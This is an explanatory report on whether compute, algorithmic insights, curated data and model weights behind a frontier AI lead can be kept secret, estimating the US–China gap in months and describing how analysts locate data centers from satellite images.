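# Which parts of a frontier AI lead can be kept secret: compute, algorithms, data and weights

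## What a lead consists of and what keeping it secret means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write, code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few companies do it, most of them American or Chinese. A country's frontier AI lead is the time a rival would need to match the country's best systems, released or not.

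The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated such a gap in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models. It wrote that its best model scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and put the distance at roughly three to six months. This estimate compares only released models, but developers also have models that they use internally or share with a few partners. If American companies hold back stronger models than DeepSeek does, the real gap is longer, but outsiders are badly placed to know whether they do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that policymakers and the public know particularly little about systems that companies run only in-house.

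### From raw text to a working model

Making a frontier model starts with data. Developers collect a huge amount of material, much of it text and computer code from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. The result is curated data, meaning training material that has been selected, cleaned or specially made. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, used 33 trillion tokens of it, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

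The next stage is pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. The network predicts the next piece of text, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats across the whole dataset. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Compute means those chips and the buildings, power and cooling they need.

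Post-training then turns this raw model into a useful one. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. In mathematics and coding, a program can grade the outputs, so curated data also includes practice tasks with automatic graders. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined more than ten of them into a single model by distillation (training one model on another's outputs to transfer some of the other model's abilities).

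Training produces a large file of weights, 1.6 trillion numbers in the case of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Answering a user's request means doing arithmetic with those numbers, which engineers call inference. Inference also needs chips, but running a single copy of the model takes far fewer than training it. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering report, describes the smaller V4 model, with 284 billion weights, running on one server with four accelerator cards and producing about 1,300 tokens per second for 64 simultaneous requests. This required the weights file, which DeepSeek had published, and a good deal of software work, but not DeepSeek's training data or training cluster.

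Algorithmic insights contribute at every stage. They are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run, such as a better filter for web pages or a network layout that needs less arithmetic. Some come more from practice than from theory. DeepSeek found and published two tricks that keep a very large training run stable, but acknowledged that it couldn't fully explain in theory why they work.

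### The AI triad and the fourth component

Three of these components, compute, algorithms and data, make up what Ben Buchanan called the AI triad in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Buchanan summarized modern AI for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long used the same division, and Buchanan proposed that officials use it too because each part raises its own policy problems.

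Buchanan's example was GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI. The engineers assembled almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion learned parameters, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. Buchanan treats these parameters, which are the weights, as part of the algorithm. That is fine for explaining what AI is, but judging secrecy requires separating the method from the weights, because guarding one is very different from guarding the other. A researcher can pass on the method by explaining it at a whiteboard, but can't pass on 175 billion numbers that way.

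Weights belong in a separate category because they are the product of the other three. RAND, an American research organization, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights result from the spending on compute, data and algorithms, so someone who steals them avoids nearly all of that spending. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the structure of the weights may reveal) and enough compute to run the model. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens.

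In RAND's follow-up study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a weights file gives its holder one working model immediately, while a new training method provides no model but improves every model its holder trains afterwards. Losing weights therefore gives away a developer's current lead, while losing insights erodes its lead in later models.

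The components overlap slightly. For example, a method for cleaning web text is an algorithmic insight, but it produces curated data. In practice, developers still treat them separately. DeepSeek published the weights of both V4 models and described its training method down to the learning rates, but it described its 33 trillion training tokens mostly by category: mathematics, code, web pages and long documents.

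### Finding out and copying

Keeping part of a lead secret can mean two different things. The part is concealable if a rival cannot find out about it, and exclusive if a rival who knows it exists cannot copy or rebuild it.

Concealment and exclusivity do not always go together. A country may be unable to hide a giant data center, yet a rival that cannot get advanced chips will not be able to build its equal. A company may hide a training technique perfectly and still lose its advantage when another team hits on the same idea. American trade secret law rests on this distinction. It gives an owner who takes reasonable measures to keep valuable information secret a remedy against theft, bribery and espionage, but not against reverse engineering or independent derivation, which the U.S. Code (2021) excludes from its definition of "improper means".

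Finding out also comes in degrees, and it helps to separate existence, size and content:

- Existence: a man has a savings account that his family has never heard of.
- Size: everyone in an office knows that a colleague draws a salary, but not how much.
- Content: diners know that a restaurant has a house sauce, and can see how much of it the kitchen uses, but do not know the recipe.

For a data center, the equivalent facts are that it exists, how many chips it holds, and which models its owner is training on it. An analyst can know any one of these well and almost nothing about the others.

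In the early history of nuclear weapons, the American government gave up one kind of secrecy while keeping another. The Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, came out on August 12, 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to the Nuclear Museum, it disclosed the laboratories and production sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. The project's existence and part of its content were no longer secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book was reviewed in Secrecy News (2021), argues that officials used such releases to strengthen the secrecy of what they withheld.

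It is harder to say whether the remaining content was exclusive. The physicist Hans Bethe held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, so a capable rival could have reached it alone. He thought the hydrogen bomb was different: "this time we have a real secret to protect." Yet Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, later worked out the hydrogen bomb secret. The government tried to suppress his drawings and eventually dropped the case, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. His case is weak evidence of unaided rediscovery, because the attempt at suppression may itself have confirmed that he was right. Most cases where a rival catches up raise the same doubt, since it can be hard to tell from outside whether the rival made the discovery independently, had a hint or stole it.

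### What to ask of each component

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that affect how hard an algorithmic insight is to protect and how much a rival would want it: its size, who has access to it, the medium it is held in, how observable it is from outside, how well it transfers to other systems, and its shelf life. With some adjustment, these properties become five questions that apply to all four components.

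- Who must know about it? Every additional person or firm is a possible leak. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, RAND observed, while most people who use the weights never need to read the file.
- What physical trace does it leave? A data center needs land, power and cooling, which is why analysts can estimate compute from satellite images. A training recipe leaves nothing to photograph. It may still show in the product: anyone who used the first "reasoning" models could see that they worked through a problem at length before answering.
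- How large is it when copied? Some valuable ideas fit into a conversation at a party. Weights fill a file large enough that its owner has some chance of noticing the transfer.
- Could a rival rediscover it unaided? If so, the most that secrecy buys is the time the rival spends searching.
- How soon does it go out of date? Between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A given set of weights therefore gets steadily cheaper to equal, even if nobody steals it.

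Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat rediscovery and obsolescence as two aspects of shelf life, but they have opposite implications for the defender. An insight that rivals will soon find for themselves may not be worth expensive protection. One that will be obsolete in a year needs protection only for that year, which is much easier than keeping a secret indefinitely.

### Secret from whom

Whether any part of a lead is secret depends on who it is being kept from. The public sees what companies choose to publish, and they have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. Part of the drop is probably due to the index's rewritten criteria and added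 companies, but some of it reflects a real decline in disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A commercial competitor can learn more than the public by testing the product systematically, hiring former employees and talking to the same suppliers. A top intelligence service can also use satellites, intercepted communications, recruited insiders and break-ins. RAND's two studies grade attackers on a five-level scale. The lowest level is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and $1,000. The highest is 1,000 specialists with years to spend, up to $1 billion for a single operation, and the legal cover and infrastructure of a state. A company can therefore hide the compute used for a particular model from its customers but fail to hide the data center from a foreign government.

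States also don't always want to hide what they have. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe the trade-off states face in peacetime between revealing a secret military capability for political advantage and concealing it to keep it effective in war. They find that states lean toward revealing when the capability could be duplicated and when it is unclear whether the adversary could counter it. When an analyst detects part of a rival's AI program, the rival may therefore have meant it to be seen.

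### First hypotheses

With a first-rank intelligence service as the audience, the starting guesses look like this. All of them are hypotheses to test against evidence.

| | Compute | Algorithmic insights | Curated data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know about it? | Builders, power companies, chip suppliers, local officials | The researchers and engineers who apply them | Data teams, contractors, outside sellers | Many people use the model; few need to read the file |
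| What physical trace does it leave? | A large one | None, though the product may give hints | Very little | None beyond the servers that hold them |
| How large is it when copied? | Nothing to copy; a rival must buy or build | From a few sentences to a large body of code | Large files | One very large file |
| Could a rival rediscover it? | Does not apply; knowledge does not supply chips | Often, given time | Public material yes; specially made material at a cost | Not the same numbers, but an equal model, given the other three components |
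| How soon does it go out of date? | Years | Weeks to years | Unclear | Months |
| Concealable? | Existence and size poorly; content (what runs on it) better | Content, for a while | Existence no; size and content fairly well | Existence, while the model is held back; content, while the file is safe |
| Exclusive? | Against a rival short of chips | Briefly | In part | Until theft or release |

The guesses about curated data are the least certain. Much of the raw material is public or for sale, which suggests that the data is not exclusive, but specially made data has become more important and developers say little about it.

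The columns also depend on one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Such a thief could still sell it to someone who has them. The same leak can therefore erase most of a country's lead over one rival and almost none over another.

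## Working out which component the lead rests on

How much a leak matters depends on what the lead rests on. A lead comes from what one country has and its rival lacks, so its causes may differ from the causes of AI progress overall. If every developer learns a trick that cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, the whole field advances and nobody gains a lead. Algorithmic insights could therefore explain much of AI's progress but little of the gap between two countries.

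### Turning an advantage into months

To compare components, analysts convert them to a single unit called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A developer with 1,000 chips has as much effective compute as a rival with 2,000 of the same chips if the developer's training method is twice as efficient.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite growth of about fivefold a year in physical compute and threefold a year in algorithmic efficiency. The two multiply, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year.

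Suppose the leader has g times as much effective compute as its rival. After t years the rival has 15^t times what it started with, so it reaches the leader's old position when 15^t equals g. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

Lead in months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(15)

A threefold advantage gives a lead of about 5 months and a tenfold advantage about 10, whether the advantage is in chips or know-how. When a developer has both, the advantages multiply and the months are added together. For example, three times the chips and twice the efficiency make a sixfold advantage, which gives a lead of about 5 + 3 = 8 months.

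The formula assumes that both sides grow equally fast. If chip controls froze the rival's physical compute while its algorithms kept improving threefold a year, closing a tenfold gap would take about 25 months. The formula also assumes that a country puts its whole advantage into its best model, but American chips belong to many companies, which use a lot of them to serve customers.

The growth rates come from older data, and newer figures are mostly lower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training budgets can grow faster than chip sales while companies devote a rising share of their chips to the largest runs, but that share can't rise forever. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate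 of 4.1-fold a year for the training budgets of notable models and puts algorithmic progress at 2.1-fold a year, below the usual estimate of 2.83-fold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from a 3x advantage | From 7x | From 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15x (compute 5x, algorithms 3x) | 5 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 8.6x (compute 4.1x, algorithms 2.1x) | 6 months | 11 months | 13 months |
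| 5.3x (compute 2.5x, algorithms 2.1x) | 8 months | 14 months | 17 months |

When growth is slower, a rival takes longer to close the same gap. It isn't clear which row best fits late 2026. The chip sales figure is recent, but the 2.1-fold figure for algorithms stops at 2023 and omits what developers have since learned about reinforcement learning. Conversions at the fifteenfold rate probably give times that are a little too short.

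### The case for compute

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, makes a bold case that a lead rests on compute. Anthropic argues that most past gains in capability came from using more compute, and that talent, data and better algorithms don't help a lab with too few chips. Labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". As models take over more of the research, a lab with more chips can also run more of them as researchers.

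Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its chip export controls. It believes that tighter controls, together with a crackdown on distillation, could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Under the formula, an elevenfold advantage gives a lead of 11 months at the fastest growth rate in the table and 17 months at the slowest. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore depends on something else, such as a rival whose compute grows more slowly than America's. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has campaigned for export controls, so it would gain if officials accepted the argument.

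A more detached version appears in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Could a "compute-poor" lab make up a tenfold gap by using its chips better? A trick only helps it catch up if the trick helps poor labs more than rich ones. If both sides benefit equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Epoch AI considers three routes:

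- Inventing better methods. Scarcity pushes poor labs toward efficiency and risky ideas, and a failed experiment costs them less than a failed giant training run costs a rich lab. But rich labs can run more experiments, which is where most of their compute goes, and they can pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, produced many of the biggest advances, including modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models.
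- Copying the leaders' methods. This works, sometimes within months, but rich labs copy too, especially from poor labs that publish their models. The copier also has to carry out a new training run while the leader moves on.
- Learning from the leaders' models. Distillation is the most promising of the three, because it clearly favors the follower. Epoch AI's weak guess is that it narrows the gap several times over without closing it.

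Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but acknowledges that the evidence is thin and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could prove this conclusion wrong.

AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. By the formula, this fivefold difference would give the United States a lead of seven months. The group forecast a lead of only three to six months, because a model draws on the chips of one project and not of a whole country. In its scenario, China gathers chips amounting to 10 percent of the world total into a single national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American advantage in compute for the best model is then only 1.5-fold to twofold, or two to three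 months by the formula.

AI Futures Project also doubts that research talent can make up for a shortage of chips. In its model, a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. The model therefore implies that having two to four times America's talent would help China very little.

Compute also matters after training ends. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at RAND, argued in 2025 that China's models were closing the gap but that America's real advantage was in compute, because a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). A country with more chips can run more copies of a model for more people even if its rival's best model is just as good, so it can have this advantage without a frontier lead.

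### The case for algorithms

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case that the lead rests on algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress as larger training runs, with each adding roughly threefold a year. Until a few years earlier, labs had published their ideas, so every serious lab had much the same methods. Once the leading labs stopped publishing, Aschenbrenner expected their methods to diverge and the lead to depend on who had the best unpublished ideas. The United States could then lose its lead by failing to protect those ideas.

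Another argument for the same view is that Chinese developers have built strong models with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta, an American company, used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference at about 11-fold. If it all came from better algorithms, it would be worth 11 months.

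It probably didn't. Sanderson and colleagues point to confounding factors, including the different chips, and note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Llama 3.1 was also a poor stand-in for the American frontier, since Meta had chosen a simple design over a more efficient one. The hours cover only the final training, not the experiments before it. AI Futures Project cites an analysis that put DeepSeek's real costs closer to $1.6 billion than to the $6 million in early news reports. Sanderson and colleagues also quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company had never lacked money and that the ban on advanced chips was the problem.

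Spending figures raise the same puzzle. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, yet the best American model scored only 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one. This is evidence against the idea that money alone buys a lead, but weaker evidence against the idea that the lead rests on compute, because private investment excludes state money and only loosely tracks how many chips a country's labs can use.

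### The cases for data, finished models and adoption

Data is hard to separate from algorithms because the usual accounting puts both into the efficiency factor, so a cleaner dataset shows up as "algorithmic progress". Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han argue for a large data effect in their September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Gundlach and colleagues cite it when they acknowledge that newer datasets could matter more than their study allows. Older evidence suggests a smaller effect. In a large comparison from 2024, most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although the makers of one new dataset reported a tenfold gain.

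A factor of three still gives a five-month lead if only one side has it. But Anthropic lists "plenty of data" among China's strengths, so specially made data is probably the only kind that could explain an American lead.

The lead may rest on finished models, because the best one helps its owner get further ahead. The makers of the Firefox browser used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went to selected partners in April 2026, to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have been the first to use it to break into American systems. Finished models may also speed up AI research. Epoch AI considers the speed-up noticeable but not yet decisive, and thinks that in a few years it could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stays the same. But the gain depends on having chips to run many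 copies of the model.

Others think the frontier is the wrong thing to measure. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, research and government rather than to reach artificial general intelligence. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees China's strength in its dozens of capable labs, each of which can change the economics of AI, while the United States has three champions. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that faster adoption and cheap exports could outweigh lower model quality.

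Revenue suggests that China hasn't yet turned broad adoption into commercial success. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In any case, adoption determines the value of a lead rather than its length. It also happens in the open, across thousands of firms, so there is little to keep secret.

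### Where algorithmic gains come from

The dispute between compute and algorithms would be easier to settle if the two were independent. Experiments suggest that they are not.

By an earlier estimate, algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain, which is ten if a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute. They let this number vary with the size of the training run, while earlier studies had mostly treated it as fixed.

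They began with ablations, experiments that remove one feature at a time and measure how much worse the model gets. They ran these on a small Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and tested features such as the method for adjusting the weights and the way the network tracks word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, which is too high because the innovations partly overlap.

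This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the team tested whether scale accounted for the rest. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and compared them with LSTMs, an older network design that Transformers replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the estimated gain from switching to Transformers reached 352-fold.

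A second innovation, Chinchilla scaling, also helped more at larger scale. It is a rule for dividing a fixed budget between model size and training data, and it corrected an earlier rule, Kaplan scaling, that put too much into model size. The correction hardly mattered for small runs but gave a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets. The two innovations together account for 88 percent of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, while improvements that help equally at any size contribute little.

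The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to small errors in the trend. Their largest model had 29 million weights, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. They did not test the effect of data, and their reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate are equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The general pattern seems more reliable than the exact numbers.

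Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, found a similar pattern with a different method. They distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose main benefit appears only in large runs. In experiments with small models at two sizes, the compute-independent advances together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse but matched the baseline as the models grew. From published results, the team estimated the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold.

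They conclude that limits on chips will slow a rival but cannot stop it, because the independent advances remain available to anyone. This seems to contradict Anthropic's conclusion, but both can be right. A one-time gain of 3.5-fold is worth five to nine months, depending on the growth rate. That would help a rival short of chips, but it would not close a tenfold gap, and the leader can use the same advances.

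The two teams disagree about some innovations. Sanderson and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as compute-dependent and about sevenfold. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain. DeepSeek relies heavily on this design, so which estimate is right affects how much of its efficiency another lab with few chips could match.

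### What ties ideas to chips, and what could break the tie

If the largest algorithmic gains grow with scale, an algorithmic lead is partly a compute lead. If two labs adopt the same new design, the lab with ten times the chips may get more than ten times as much effective compute. Scale also helps a lab find good ideas, because an innovation that looks modest or even harmful in a small test may prove valuable in a large one, and only some labs have enough compute to run large tests.

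The second point is weaker than it looks. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's and DeepSeek's models and worked out how much compute the original researchers needed for each. About half would have been possible on eight H100 chips, or with the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed hardly any computation, because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

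A count of innovations is a poor measure of their value, though, and half of them may bring much less than half of the gain. Barnett also notes that the papers report successful experiments and leave out failures, that later tests at full scale often cost far more than the original work, and that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic are missing entirely. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s.

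The Transformer is the most informative example in Barnett's list. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, yet Gundlach and colleagues credit the design with most of the algorithmic progress they could explain. A small lab could have discovered it, but only labs with large budgets could get the full benefit. So having many chips seems to matter a lot for using an idea and fairly little for coming up with it.

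A large innovation that works equally well at small scale could break the link. Reasoning models may have come close, but other labs released their own within months of OpenAI's first, in some cases using several times less training compute, so OpenAI's advantage was brief. Scarce compute could also push Chinese labs toward designs that suit modest hardware, as Barnett suggests.

A rival could also obtain enough chips that the two sides would differ mainly in know-how, and Aschenbrenner's argument would then apply in full. A secret that is of little use to a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could let a lab with nearly as much compute overtake the leader.

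AI systems that do research could make chips more or less important. If they produce ideas much faster than labs can test them, the labs with the most chips will benefit most, as AI Futures Project expects. If they become good at predicting, without large tests, which ideas will work, chips will matter less for discovery.

### The gap in 2026

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from an American developer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale and adjusts for their difficulty.

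In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI also said the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes that the gap is widening, citing independent measurements in which it stays roughly constant, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

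The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of web page coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an independent analysis, found that the gap depended heavily on the benchmark. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

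The gap in cybersecurity was larger than headlines implied. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the most recent frontier models. Chris McGuire put the difference at about six months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Still, followers had gained ground in this field. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a UK AISI finding that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both open-weight models in that comparison were Chinese.

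News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller, because a few percent can correspond to months of progress. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, and the best models in mid-2026 scored around 160. Six months of progress was therefore seven points, or less than 5 percent of the score.

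The direction of measurement matters even more. Most published figures are backward-looking. They give the time since an American model first did what the best Chinese model does now. A frontier lead is the time a rival still needs to catch up, including with models that the public cannot use. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April release, nearly twice the backward-looking gap. This forecast is less certain than the backward-looking figure. It may still be too low, since Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since February and American labs may have had stronger ones.

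The difference in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself, a roughly sevenfold difference. Estimates from customs records can miss smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately puts at about a third of China's compute through 2025. They also don't account for who rents the chips. Chinese labs use data centers abroad, so they have access to more compute than is located in China.

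China's own production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

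### Checking the views against the gap

If the lead depended only on compute, a sevenfold advantage would mean a lead of about nine months at the fastest growth rate and 11 to 14 months at the slower ones. That fits scaling01's forward-looking estimate fairly well, but the backward-looking gap is shorter, at around five months. This corresponds to a threefold advantage, so Chinese labs seem to have made up a further factor of about two that China's share of the world's chips does not explain.

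Chinese labs' progress could come from more efficient methods, chips abroad or distillation. According to McGuire, the White House stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American labs. If that is true, it is direct evidence of where the model's performance came from. AI Futures Project also pointed out that American companies divide their chips among many projects. None of this requires Chinese algorithms to be better than American ones.

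Compute alone is not enough for a lead. Epoch AI notes that the models with the most training compute are not always the best, and suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

Aschenbrenner's view implies that the gap should have grown as American labs became more secretive. Disclosure has fallen, as the transparency index by Wan and colleagues showed, but the gap in months has stayed about the same. Either the secrets are leaking, or rivals are rediscovering them, or they matter less than Aschenbrenner thought. Support for the other version of the algorithms view, in which lean Chinese labs overtake wasteful American ones, depends on the measure. If trends held, Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI.

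The data view's implications are less clear. If the best training material now consists partly of other models' outputs, a follower with access to American models should stay close behind but have trouble getting ahead. This has happened, but the compute view implies the same pattern, so it doesn't help to choose between them. If the lead rests on finished models, the forward-looking gap should exceed the backward-looking one, because the leader keeps its best systems to itself, and it does by several months. The adoption view implies nothing in particular about capability.

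The American lead probably rests mainly on compute. Algorithmic insights, special data and unreleased models add to it, but most of them are worth more to a country that also has the chips. If so, the lead depends mostly on the component that is hardest to hide, though a rival cannot copy it just by learning about it. This judgment would change if China obtained far more chips or if someone found a large algorithmic gain that worked at any scale.

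Events in late 2026 are testing which component the lead rests on. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the American government and American AI companies moved in November to restrict Chinese developers' access to both chips and models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half speed and fall about six months further behind a steady leader each year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a gap of up to nine months.

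A longer gap in 2027 would support the compute view, but Chinese labs are losing chips and distillation at the same time, so either loss could explain it. A lab that lost only one of them would provide better evidence, for example a company that kept its rented chips abroad but could no longer query American models.

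## Estimating a rival's compute from outside

If the American lead rests mainly on compute, each side will want to know how many AI chips the other has. The chips are indoors, but most of the equipment that powers and cools them is outside, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centers using satellite images that anyone can buy, along with permits, news reports and company statements. The database covers a little under half of the world's AI compute. A leading intelligence service should do at least as well.

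Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts find a site, date its construction, estimate how much electricity its computers can draw, and convert that figure into a number of chips.

### Finding and dating a site

The search for a data center usually starts with a written clue, such as a company announcement, a permit or a social media post. Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report. Its analysts looked through satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large new buildings there, and identified them by comparing them with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Sometimes a search for one site turns up others. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

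The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to find in satellite images unless the searcher already knows roughly where they are. A government that controls its press and publishes no permits can therefore slow the search, though a large site is still easy to photograph once someone looks in the right district.

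From above, a data center resembles a warehouse or factory. Three features in combination set it apart:

- Cooling units. These are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators. Most run on diesel and stand in a row alongside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building of its own, but the cables still come out.

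A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

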